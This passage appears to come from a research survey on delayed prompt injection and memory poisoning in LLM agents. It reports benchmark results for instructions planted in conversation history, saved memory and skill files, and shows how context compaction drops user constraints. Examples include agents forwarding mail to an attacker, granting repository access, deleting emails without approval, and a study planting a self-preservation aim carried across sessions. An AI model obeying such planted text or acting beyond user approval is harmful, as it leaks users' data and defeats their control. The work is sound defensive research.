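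An injection's influence can also grow with time. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tracked planted facts, instructions and personas over 20 turns. In 4 of its 12 test conditions, the planted behaviour was absent at the turn of injection and present in all five runs by turn 20. Five runs per condition is very few, but the result is a reason to test at several delays before assuming a dormant instruction fades.

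## How the place of storage and the delay change the effect

Szczepaniak and colleagues left the planted text in the conversation and sent the trigger one turn later. Deployed agents also store text elsewhere and keep it for much longer. An assistant that reads the stranger's email on Monday might copy the request into its saved notes, and the user might not say "thanks" until Friday.

### One instruction in history, memory or a skill file

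Li and colleagues call cases like this *sleeper attacks* and built a benchmark for them. They define these attacks by two stages. In the planting stage, a tool returns the attacker's text while the agent is handling an ordinary request, and the text enters the agent's persistent state. In the triggering stage, a later harmless request from the user sets off the harmful action.

The benchmark, released in May 2026 and revised in October, has 474 base cases covering six kinds of harm. Each case has four versions, for a total of 1,896 instances. In the baseline version, the text is an instruction to take the action within the same request. The other three versions store the text in the conversation history, in a memory of saved notes, or in a skill file, which the agent reads for guidance before using a group of tools.

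Seven models ran every instance. These are their attack success rates for planted instructions, with 162 runs behind each figure:

| Model | Same request | History | Memory | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 74.1% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 13.0% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
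| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 13.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Mean | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

On average, the delayed versions succeeded at least three times as often as the baseline, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 carried out none of the instructions left in its conversation history, so its true rate there is probably below 2.3%. But it carried out about 35% of those in memory and in skill files, so a tester who checked only the conversation would have wrongly judged it safe. Llama-3.3-70B showed the opposite pattern, carrying out 42% of the instructions in its history and none of those in skill files.

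Li and colleagues' conclusion that planted instructions work best in skill files depends on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without it, the mean success rate would be about 30% for skill files and 34% for memory. Three models were most vulnerable through history, three others through memory, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro through skill files.

### What else differs between the versions

The four versions differ in wording as well as storage, because Li and colleagues wrote a separate template for each one and tuned the templates on another model. The baseline template is a direct order to the agent, while the history template presents the same request as an unfinished task from the user. Some of the gap between 8.8% and 27.0% may therefore come from the false claim that the user had made the request, which would make it more persuasive at any delay.

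Memory and skill files also brought the planted text back into the context just before the agent handled the triggering request. The agents had standing instructions to review their memory at the start of each request, and to read the general skill file for a group of tools before using any of them. In the history version, the planted text stayed among older text. It may also matter that a saved note looks like something the agent or the user chose to keep. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could repeat the planted text just before the trigger, once as a tool result and once as a saved note.

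A model's ability also limits the results, as the near-zero rates for the small Qwen3-4B in memory and skill files suggested. Even the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, carried out 52.5% of the instructions in its history but only 11.7% of those in memory and 9.9% of those in skill files. Any protection that comes from a model's poor use of memory and skill files would disappear as models improve.

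Most of these attacks also have a very loose condition, since the templates ask the agent to act when a new request comes in. Li and colleagues, however, describe the trigger in the history cases as tied to the tool the request needs. The benchmark has no runs with a neutral later message, so its rates measure how often agents carried out delayed orders, not whether they waited for a particular event.

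A language model simulated the tools in the main benchmark. Li and colleagues also tested 50 planted instructions per model in OpenCode, a coding agent that executed real tool calls. Qwen3.5-Plus carried out 46% of the instructions and DeepSeek-V3.2 18%, so the effect does not depend on simulated tools.

### Missing details and false facts

In one variant, the planted instruction leaves out details that the attacker could not know, and the agent has to ask the user for them. In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Plus about coffee shops, and the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. It gave the collaborator access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops.

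These attacks succeeded in 0.5% of baseline runs, 25.7% of runs with the instruction stored in history, 31.5% with it in memory and 39.0% with it in skill files. In the delayed versions, the agents obtained every detail they needed in about half of the runs and completed the attack in 62.4% of those. The simulated user handed over the details unless it explicitly refused. A real user might question why a search for coffee needs a repository, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

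The other variant plants a false fact, such as a wrong product number, without an instruction to act on it. In one case, the user later asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted a different one. The storage places rank differently in this variant, with false facts succeeding in 68.9% of runs with history, 58.8% with skill files and 40.7% with memory, against 14.1% in the baseline. The agent does what the user asked with the wrong details, so it doesn't need to adopt a goal from the attacker. Qwen3.5-Flash used 80% of the false facts in its history but carried out only 13% of the planted instructions there.

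### Twenty requests later

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the trigger only for false facts, and only on Qwen3.5-Plus. Each figure comes from roughly 150 runs:

| Where the false fact was | Shortest distance | 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| Skill file | 68.5% | 63.1% |

The fall in the history is too large for chance to explain easily, but chance could easily explain the falls of five to seven points in memory and skill files. This pattern fits the idea that rereading matters, since an agent that opens a skill file at request 20 reads the false fact again.

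The sweep doesn't show how long a conditional instruction lasts. With a false fact, the agent only has to look up a value for an action the user requested. A conditional instruction also requires it to notice the trigger and do something the user didn't ask for. Conditional instructions may therefore fade faster. In Zhou and colleagues' *SEAL*, most models stopped following one within 20 steps.

Starting a new session removes the history but leaves memory and skill files in place. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction without carrying it out, Li and colleagues gave the agent another triggering request in a new session. Counting both sessions, the share of saved instructions that it carried out rose from 41.0% to 85.6% for those in memory, but only from 27.2% to 28.6% for those in skill files.

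About three-quarters of the memory notes that failed in the first session worked in the second. A second chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because the first attempt worked less than half the time and these notes had already failed once. Perhaps the notes looked more trustworthy to the model once the web page they came from was no longer in the context. Whatever the cause, a dormant instruction can become more effective after a delay, so closing the conversation may help the attacker.

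### Steps in time and steps of influence

Turns and tokens both measure how much has happened since the agent read the planted text, but they can overstate the delay if the agent reads the text again. If an agent writes the stranger's request into a note at turn 2 and opens the note at turn 30, just before the user says "thanks", the request is 28 turns old, but a copy of it is only a few hundred tokens back in the context.

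Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, offer a way to measure this from an agent's log. They treat each event, such as a message, a tool call or a result, as a point and link every event to the next. The number of links from the planted text to a sensitive action is the *sequence distance*, *D*<sub>T</sub>. They then add links for recorded connections:

- from saving a note to reading it later
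- from a result that contains an identifier to a call that uses it
- from a message to the tool calls issued with it
- from a tool call to its result

The *influence distance*, *D*<sub>I</sub>, is the length of the shortest path through all these links. Extra links can't make the shortest path longer, so *D*<sub>I</sub> is never larger than *D*<sub>T</sub>, and the difference between them is the gap *G*. In one run of 26 events, the agent sent an email 16 steps after reading the planted text, but the influence distance was five.

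Across 454 pairs of planted text and sensitive action, the median distance was 23 steps counted by sequence and 12 counted by influence, and the median gap between the two counts was 9. Part of the gap comes from linking each call to its result, though a call and its result could be regarded as a single event. Without those links, the median gap drops to 3. In a set of shorter banking tasks, about two-thirds of the pairs had no gap.

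A short path shows that the text could have reached the action, and does not prove that it influenced the model. Hossain and Haldar tested whether the gap helps to predict an attack's success, using 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their fitted model for the probability of success *p* is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1.645-0.110\,D_T+0.066\,G+1.168\,L+1.334\,M$$

where *L* is 1 for attacks that save a note and act on it later, and *M* distinguishes the two language models. Each extra step in time lowers the odds of success by about 10%, and ten steps lower them by two-thirds. At the same distance, delayed attacks had about 3.2 times the odds of immediate ones, though they also had different goals.

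The coefficient for the gap is positive, as expected if a closer connection makes attacks more effective, but it could be zero (*p* = 0.088). Influence distance is a promising way to describe a run, but it has not yet been shown to predict the outcome. Newer models may need a different test, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly every attack and Hossain and Haldar had to leave them out of the fit.

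An experimenter who studies delay could report turns, tokens and influence distance together. It would also help to record the number of tokens since the planted text last entered the context, which may matter more than the number since the agent first read it.

### A summary written before the trigger

In long sessions, compaction can abruptly change how far back an instruction sits in the context. An instruction from 80,000 tokens ago may end up near the start of a short new context, or it may be lost. The summariser has to keep or drop it before the user's next message arrives.

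Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, turn this into a formal problem. Let *X* be the history and *q* a later query, such as the user's next message. A compactor, Cond, turns the history into a summary of at most *B* bits. The model, Int, has to answer from the summary and the query alone:

$$\hat a=\mathrm{Int}(\mathrm{Cond}(X),\,q),\qquad |\mathrm{Cond}(X)|\le B$$

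The compactor must summarise *X* without seeing *q*. This is the same problem as *one-way communication*, in which Alice knows *X*, Bob knows *q*, and Alice may send Bob one message before he answers. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Known limits on such messages therefore apply to every compactor, however capable.

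Under such a limit, no short summary can cover every event that might trigger a conditional instruction. Suppose that each of *n* possible triggers may or may not have an instruction attached. There are then 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible histories, and any two of them require different behaviour for at least one trigger. A summary that always leads to the right behaviour must therefore be different for each history, which takes about *n* bits.

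One planted sentence would fit into almost any summary, though, so its survival depends more on which content the summariser prioritises than on space. A conditional instruction is more likely to be kept than an incidental fact, because it specifies the event that would make it relevant. The theory also covers only a single compaction, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated compaction as an open problem.

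Current summarisers are far from the theoretical limit. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether an item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, did much better at the same size.

### Which instructions survive

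Summaries keep the content of a task more reliably than the rules for doing it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 requirements from 44 real coding sessions, all given by users before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

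Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. In a benchmark where agents rebuild a program, the prompt contains three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a lost rule is not recovered. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information they need to continue the task, and they can continue without the rules.

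Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of users' constraints survived compaction on average. They mostly tested smaller open models, and they put each constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, which probably explains much of the difference from 81%. In one set of agent records, about 90% of constraints survived when the context had only 10,000 tokens. Survival was also generally higher when the constraint came late in the context or when the user labelled it as important.

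Their most relevant experiment tests a user's instruction to hold back an action until a condition is met. The agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards the user asked it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

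Compaction can remove an agent's own decisions too. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a coding session in which the agent had settled on a plan in its reasoning but had not yet started to build it. They reran the session from just before its first compaction. The agent followed the plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with the default summary, and in 24 of 35 with a record that kept its earlier messages word for word. The word-for-word method is their own design and the case is a single session, but a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, gave a similar result. It followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of their method and in none of 20 with the default summary.

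An agent that decides to ignore the stranger's email could lose that decision in the same way. If the summary keeps the request but omits the refusal, the agent may have to judge the request again when the user says "thanks", with less information than before.

### What compaction does to a stranger's text

Attackers' text often survives when a session is summarised. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, had GPT-4o-mini summarise banking sessions that contained an attacker's account number. With the default prompt from Claude Code, the summary kept the number in 26 of 40 cases. Lengthening the session with harmless tool calls, before or after the attacker's text, did not make the summary less likely to keep the number. Stronger summarisers usually flagged planted instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged planted data.

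The summary can also hide who wrote the text. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. A stranger's request that first arrived in a tool result would then reach the model in a user message. Ye and colleagues showed that models already confuse commands in tool results with the user's own words, and inserting the summary as a user message removes one of the cues that could prevent this mistake.

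The effect also depends on how the summary describes the request. Summaries written with the prompt from the coding tool Gemini CLI recorded the attacker's transfer as blocked, while those written with the prompt from another tool, OpenHands, listed it as pending work. Fei and colleagues gave these summaries to a model that decides which actions an agent may take. When a summary had kept the account number, the model named that account in its permissions in 3 of 20 cases for Gemini CLI and 9 of 11 for OpenHands.

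*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the problem that summaries can contain rules nobody gave. According to Woolford and Suzuki, false approvals in agents' own summaries have led to unauthorised actions.

### Dormant instructions after compaction

None of these compaction studies follows a planted conditional instruction through a summary to its trigger. In the email example, four outcomes seem possible, and the four-cell design would distinguish most of them:

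| What the summary does with the request | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | The agent does not forward the mail, with or without "thanks" |
| Keeps it with a warning | The agent forwards the mail less often after "thanks" |
| Keeps it but not its source | The agent forwards the mail more often after "thanks" |
| Keeps the action but not the condition | The agent may forward the mail without waiting for "thanks" |

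The last outcome would lower *D*, the measure of conditional adoption, while making the agent more dangerous, which is another reason to report all four rates. Compaction could also drop a user's rule that would have stopped the attack, such as a ban on sending mail outside the company. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often lose such rules. Compaction rewrites only the history, so leaving the request out of the summary would not end the attack if the agent had already copied the request into memory or a skill file.

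Woolford and Suzuki's method would suit a direct test. An experimenter could compact some copies of a saved session, leave others whole and run the four-cell comparison on both. The experimenter should also score each summary on whether it keeps the action, the condition and the source. A model writes a different summary each time, so the test needs many summaries of each session. Twenty runs from a single summary give little evidence of what another summary would keep.

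## Separating storing an instruction from acting on it

When the user says "thanks" in a later session, the agent forwards the mail only if it stored the stranger's request, retrieves it and then follows it. An attack success rate combines all of these steps. For example, Li and colleagues report a 35% success rate for GPT-5.4 with instructions planted in memory, which doesn't show which step failed in the other 65% of attempts.

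### From the email to the action

The chain has five stages. The agent *reads* the email. The agent, or separate software that watches the conversation, *writes* the request to memory. The memory system *keeps* it while adding, merging and deleting other notes. In a later session, the agent or its software *retrieves* the request, and the agent *acts* on it. But according to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent may ignore a retrieved memory, reject it as irrelevant or inconsistent, or give more weight to other evidence.

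If the rate for each stage counts only runs that passed all the earlier stages, the end-to-end rate is the product:

$$P(\text{attack})=P(\text{read})\,P(\text{write}\mid\text{read})\,P(\text{keep}\mid\text{write})\,P(\text{retrieve}\mid\text{keep})\,P(\text{act}\mid\text{retrieve})$$

Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Read | Write | Keep | Retrieve | Act | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
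| A | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 18% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 18% |

Agent A rarely saves a stranger's request, agent B saves it but rarely finds it again, and agent C finds it but usually declines to follow it. If the developer improves the memory search so that every agent always retrieves what it has stored, agents A and C still follow the request 18% of the time, while agent B's rate rises to 90%, because its low rate came from a poor search tool rather than caution.

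Rates for the later stages are based on fewer runs. Agent A writes the request in only 40 of 200 runs, so its 90% rate is calculated from those 40. An experimenter can get more runs for the later stages by putting the request directly into memory, but those runs don't test the agent's own wording.

### Four sessions linked by memory

Leong designed an experiment that scores whether an agent stores an instruction separately from whether it acts on it. The agent has a collection of company documents, a memory and an email tool. Each run has four sessions, and the software wipes the conversation between sessions but keeps the memory and documents. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. The documents include a fake compliance memo that requires a copy of every outgoing email to go to an outside address. The next two sessions involve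 unrelated tasks. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email.

The user asks the agent to save the rules to memory and later to review them, so the agent probably writes and retrieves them more often than it would in ordinary use. The drafting tool's output also encourages the last step, because it includes an instruction to call the sending tool next, though it doesn't name a recipient.

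Leong counted the rule as stored if the memory contained the attacker's address after the first session, and counted a run as a leak if the agent addressed an email to the attacker in any session. In October 2026, Leong tested 29 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic through their online interfaces, with 40 runs for each of four models and 10 for each of the other 25, for a total of 410.

These results replace an earlier set affected by a bug. The memory tool had saved each rule's name but not its text, so the agents found nothing to follow when they looked it up. They had called the save tool as expected, and Leong had concluded that most leading models stored the rule but rarely acted on it. With the tool fixed, GPT-5.1 leaked the data in 10 of 10 runs, and when Leong put the bug back on the same day, it leaked in none of 10. OpenAI's o3 leaked the data in 0 of 40 runs in the old results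 and 9 of 10 in the new ones. The storage failure had made the models appear to hold back from acting on the rule, and counting calls to the save tool could not reveal it. Leong now reads the memory back after the first session of every run.

### Eleven models that leaked nothing

In the corrected results, seven models leaked in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven leaked less often. The other eleven never leaked, for at least five different reasons:

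| Models | Runs with the address in memory | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40, 33 and 31 of 40 | They stored the address but sent almost no email to anyone |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | 1, 2 and 4 of 10 | They stored the address only inside security warnings |
| GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 10 each | They usually saved something, but never the address |
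| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 10 | It saved nothing, and in 8 runs wrote that it was declining to |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 10 | A content filter ended the session before it could save anything |

An end-to-end test would give all of these models the same score. Opus 5's result is not evidence about the model's judgement, because the filter activated whenever a search returned a document. Leong did not examine what the three models in the middle row saved instead.

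Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 stored the address in all 10 runs but leaked in only 1, while its successor, GPT-5.1, leaked in all 10.

### Asking for a draft and asking for an email

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had no leaks in 40 runs, which puts the upper end of the interval for each model's leak rate at about 9%. They looked like the clearest cases of models that store an instruction without acting on it, but the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news to put in it. In most runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a template and said the week's updates were missing. In 39 of 40 runs, its reply also named the attacker's address as part of a rule that applied.

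Leong then ran a follow-up that changed only the last session. The user now supplied three project updates and asked the agent to draft the email and send it to the team.

| Model | Draft only: any email sent | Draft only: leaked | Asked to send: any email sent | Asked to send: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
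| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 (for comparison) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The planted rule applied to outgoing email, and in the first version these three models sent almost none, so its condition was hardly ever met. In the four-cell design, those runs are closer to the cell with the instruction but no trigger, where a rate near zero is expected. They are weak evidence of what the models would do at the trigger, where GPT-5.4 turned out to leak every time.

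Leong changed both the project news and the permission to send, so the follow-up can't show which one made the difference. Leong also wrote the new request after seeing the first results and tried it on only three of the eleven models. Even so, the follow-up shows that the original zeros were not evidence of resistance.

It also shows where the remaining attacks stopped. GPT-5.6-sol stored a plain forwarding rule in 5 of its 20 runs and followed it in all five. In seven others it stored a note asking for the rule to be verified first, and in eight it stored no address. None of those fifteen runs leaked. Haiku stored a plain rule in 12 runs and followed it in six. The two models' leak rates therefore break down quite differently:

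$$\text{GPT-5.6-sol: }\tfrac{5}{20}\times\tfrac{5}{5}=25\%\qquad\text{Haiku 4.5: }\tfrac{12}{20}\times\tfrac{6}{12}=30\%$$

GPT-5.6-sol seems to have been more selective in storing instructions, and Haiku in following the ones it stored. But the counts are small. The interval for 5 of 5 extends down to 57% and the interval for 6 of 12 extends up to 75%, so the models may not really differ in how often they follow an instruction once it is stored.

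Across both models, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain rule in memory leaked, compared with none of the other 23. A cautious note may keep the agent that later reads it from leaking. Alternatively, whatever made the model cautious in the first session may have made it cautious again in the fourth. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by copying a cautious note into runs where the model had stored a plain one.

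### What blocking each stage does

Leong also tested six defences on nine models with downloadable weights. Half of the 5,040 runs had no attack. The models were chosen because they were vulnerable, and they saved the rule in every attack run, so the comparison covers only what happened after the rule was saved.

Without a defence, 89% of attacks succeeded. Two filters on the user's messages made no difference, because the memo arrived through the document search. Two filters on retrieved documents scanned the memo but never flagged it. Security rules in the system prompt lowered the rate to 78%, entirely because of one model whose results Leong could not reproduce. Removing the tool that reads stored memories lowered it to 11%, and to zero for the seven models with reproducible results. For those models, the attack depended on retrieving the stored rule. Nearly every model behaved identically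 in all 40 runs of a condition, so the effective sample size is closer to the handful of models than to the thousands of runs.

When Leong removed the memory-reading tool from three other models, they searched the documents again, found the same text in the memo and leaked in 33% to 98% of runs. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs without the memory-reading tool, but in none of 285 runs when it also could not search the documents.

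An instruction can also block the last stage in some models. When the system prompt told the agent not to follow rules from memory, GPT-5.1 went from leaking in all 50 runs to none, while GPT-4.1-mini still leaked in all 50.

### False memories about the user

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues planted false statements about the user in an assistant's memory. For example, a document might lead the assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, or always wants exported files uploaded to a particular site. The researchers used a language model to search for wording that would get such statements saved, then tried this approach on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these, 500 were about opinions, preferences and personal details, and 200 about actions an agent might take.

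They tested the later stages separately, using 400 of the false memories. In a new session, the user asked for something either related or unrelated to the memory. The table gives the share of false memories each model wrote when it controlled its own memory, and how often a memory shaped its behaviour once it was in the context of a related request:

| Model | Preferences: written | Preferences: used | Actions: written | Actions: used |
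|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions, but it acted on them 60% of the time when they were in its context. It was therefore protected mostly by not saving them, which would not help if another model sharing the same memory had already done so. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false preference but used fewer than half of them.

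Whether the later request was related to the false memory mattered even more than the choice of model. A separate memory manager retrieved 90 to 98% of the false memories for related requests and 3 to 18% for unrelated ones. Even when the memory was in the context, models acted on it in at most 17% of cases with unrelated requests. This resembles the contrast between a trigger and a neutral message, although an unrelated task may also give the agent no occasion to upload a file.

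Multiplying these rates doesn't reliably give the end-to-end rate. For GPT-5.4 and actions, the product of 97% written, 98% retrieved and 83% used is 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model is 66%. The stage rates came from separate tests, so they don't necessarily describe the same cases. Testing the stages separately was still useful because Sonnet 4.6 saved only about 15 of the action memories, too few to measure what it would do with them.

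The model that talks to the user may not be the one that writes the memory. In a second set-up, a separate manager model wrote the memory and saw only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so it could save a false statement only if the statement appeared in the reply. Most write rates were lower than in the first set-up, but they depended heavily on the manager. On the same conversations, they averaged 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A write rate reported for GPT-5.4 therefore depends partly on the software around it.

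### One model in two agents

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) show how much that software matters. They ran the 3,240 attack cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The cases cover four ways for text to enter memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to save something, save what it judges relevant under a standing policy, save a summary when the context fills up, or turn a finished task into a reusable skill.

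One type of attack uses a condition. The planted text asks the agent to save something once the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply, like the document Rehberger used against Gemini's memory. The condition therefore controls the writing and not the later action. MPBench calls the share of cases written to memory its "attack success rate", so its headline figures are not comparable with those of most other studies. Its second rate gives the share of written memories that shaped a later response. Multiplying the two gives an end-to-end rate:

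| Agent and attack | Written | Used later, if written | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, explicit request | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenClaw, conditional request | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Hermes, explicit request | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Hermes, conditional request | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |

OpenClaw saved the conditional requests almost four times as often as the explicit ones, yet the end-to-end rates were nearly equal. The higher write rates fit Szczepaniak and colleagues' finding that a condition helps an injection get past a model. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw loads a memory only if the agent chooses to search for it. Dash and colleagues think this is why written memories influenced Hermes so much more.

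### Copies in later sessions

The "keep" stage can do more than preserve the original text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of sessions and planted one instruction in each sequence, usually in the first session. They tested five memory systems, recording in each later session whether planted content came back and whether the agent acted on it.

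With GPT-5.6-Luna, the memory system Graphiti stored the instruction in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later sessions. Another system, A-MEM, stored it about as often and returned it in 90%. When a system returned planted content, the agent acted on it in 14 to 24% of cases, depending on the system. The researchers then had a language model improve the planted text for each system. With Letta, this raised retrieval only from 65% to 72%, but it raised the rate at which the agent acted on retrieved content from 24% to 64%.

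An agent that retrieves an instruction and follows it may save a record that it did so. The next session can then retrieve the first entry, the new record or both. When a session retrieved planted content, that content included these later records in 18 to 40% of cases with the original text and 37 to 63% with the improved text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established practice. Deleting the first entry would leave the others in place. Even the first session can produce several entries. In Leong's defence experiment, four of the models saved the planted material under more than one name in nearly every run without a defence.

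Most of these tests began with an empty or nearly empty memory. When Yang and colleagues first filled it with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's retrieval rate in mixed tasks fell from 56% to 8%, and the agent never acted on the instruction. With the memory system Memora, the agent still acted on the instruction at least once in 45% of runs. A test on a fresh account may therefore overstate the risk to a long-standing user, by an amount that depends on the memory system.

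### Repair after an attack

An instruction can also lose its condition when an agent writes it to memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the account details without the date, so it treats the temporary instruction as permanent and in July pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

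The benchmark has 310 cases, each run once on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84% of cases, the agent recalled it in 76%, it influenced the agent's decisions in 54%, and the full attack succeeded in 50%. The largest drop was between recall and influence on decisions. The averages cover more than indirect injections, because in some cases the planted text arrived in a message from the user, which an agent has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

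*MemSecBench* also tests whether the agent can repair its memory after it has been poisoned. The agent gets a copy of the poisoned memory and a general repair request that doesn't identify the planted content. Agents removed or neutralised that content in 86% of cases, kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56%. Results could differ greatly between agents using the same memory system and language model. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, the repair succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes. A user who asks an agent to remove a stranger's instruction could therefore also lose one of their own, such as the request to send Ana's report to the board.

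## Telling an adopted goal from a followed instruction

An agent that finds the stranger's request in its notes on Friday and forwards the mail may only be following a sentence it has read. This still counts as adoption, which requires only that the instruction changed what the agent would do at the trigger. If the agent has a goal, we should also expect it to work towards the same outcome in situations the instruction didn't cover.

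Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as a rational agent with aims whenever that gives useful predictions. Using this stance requires no claim about what happens inside the system, so experiments on behaviour can decide whether the word "goal" is justified. Behaviour that looks goal-directed could also have two simpler explanations. The model may be continuing the pattern of earlier turns in its context, or it may be obeying whichever plausible authority it read last, including a note that looks like its own.

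### Five tests

The trials proposed below can all use the same user request, "when Ana's report arrives, send it to the board." Each needs an otherwise identical control trial in which the user never makes the request.

The experimenter makes the sending tool fail when the report arrives, to see whether the agent finds another way to deliver it. The board can also read a shared folder that the request didn't mention. An agent that is only completing a pattern should repeat the failed call or stop. One that puts the report in the folder is still trying to get it to the board, though an obedient assistant might do this too, because it understands what the user wants.

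The agent should also recognise the condition in new wording. In one copy of the conversation, a colleague sends the report under the title "third-quarter figures". In another, Ana writes that her report will be late. An agent that acts only on the colleague's message is responding to the event rather than the wording. This is weak evidence of a goal, since good reading comprehension would be enough to explain it.

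Preparatory steps are stronger evidence of an adopted goal. Suppose the board's addresses are in a folder that closes at noon, the report is due at three, and the agent learns about the closure at ten, while doing other work. If it copies the addresses before noon much more often than in the clean twin, it is preparing for a trigger that hasn't occurred yet. In Li and colleagues' tests, some agents asked users for missing details, but only after the triggering request.

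In the correction test, the user says that the board no longer needs the report, and the report arrives five turns later. An agent that sends it anyway, but can repeat the correction when asked in a copy of the conversation, hasn't simply forgotten the correction. It may still be acting from habit, as GPT-5.2 seemed to do when it gave reminders that users no longer needed. If the agent doesn't send the report, that also says little about whether it had adopted the goal, because a good assistant gives up a goal when the user cancels it.

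Finally, the session can end before the report arrives. The agent has a memory tool, but nobody asks it to save anything. The experimenter checks whether the agent leaves a note, and whether a new instance given only that note sends the report.

### Goals written into notes

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, ran a harmful version of the notes trial in 20 scenarios. In the first session, a system prompt gives the agent a misaligned aim, such as preventing its own replacement, but the agent lacks the tool, permission or occasion to act on it. In the second session, the agent has an ordinary system prompt, an unrelated task and the means to act. Only the memory carries over from the first session. A run counts as a success if the first agent saves the aim and the second carries it out.

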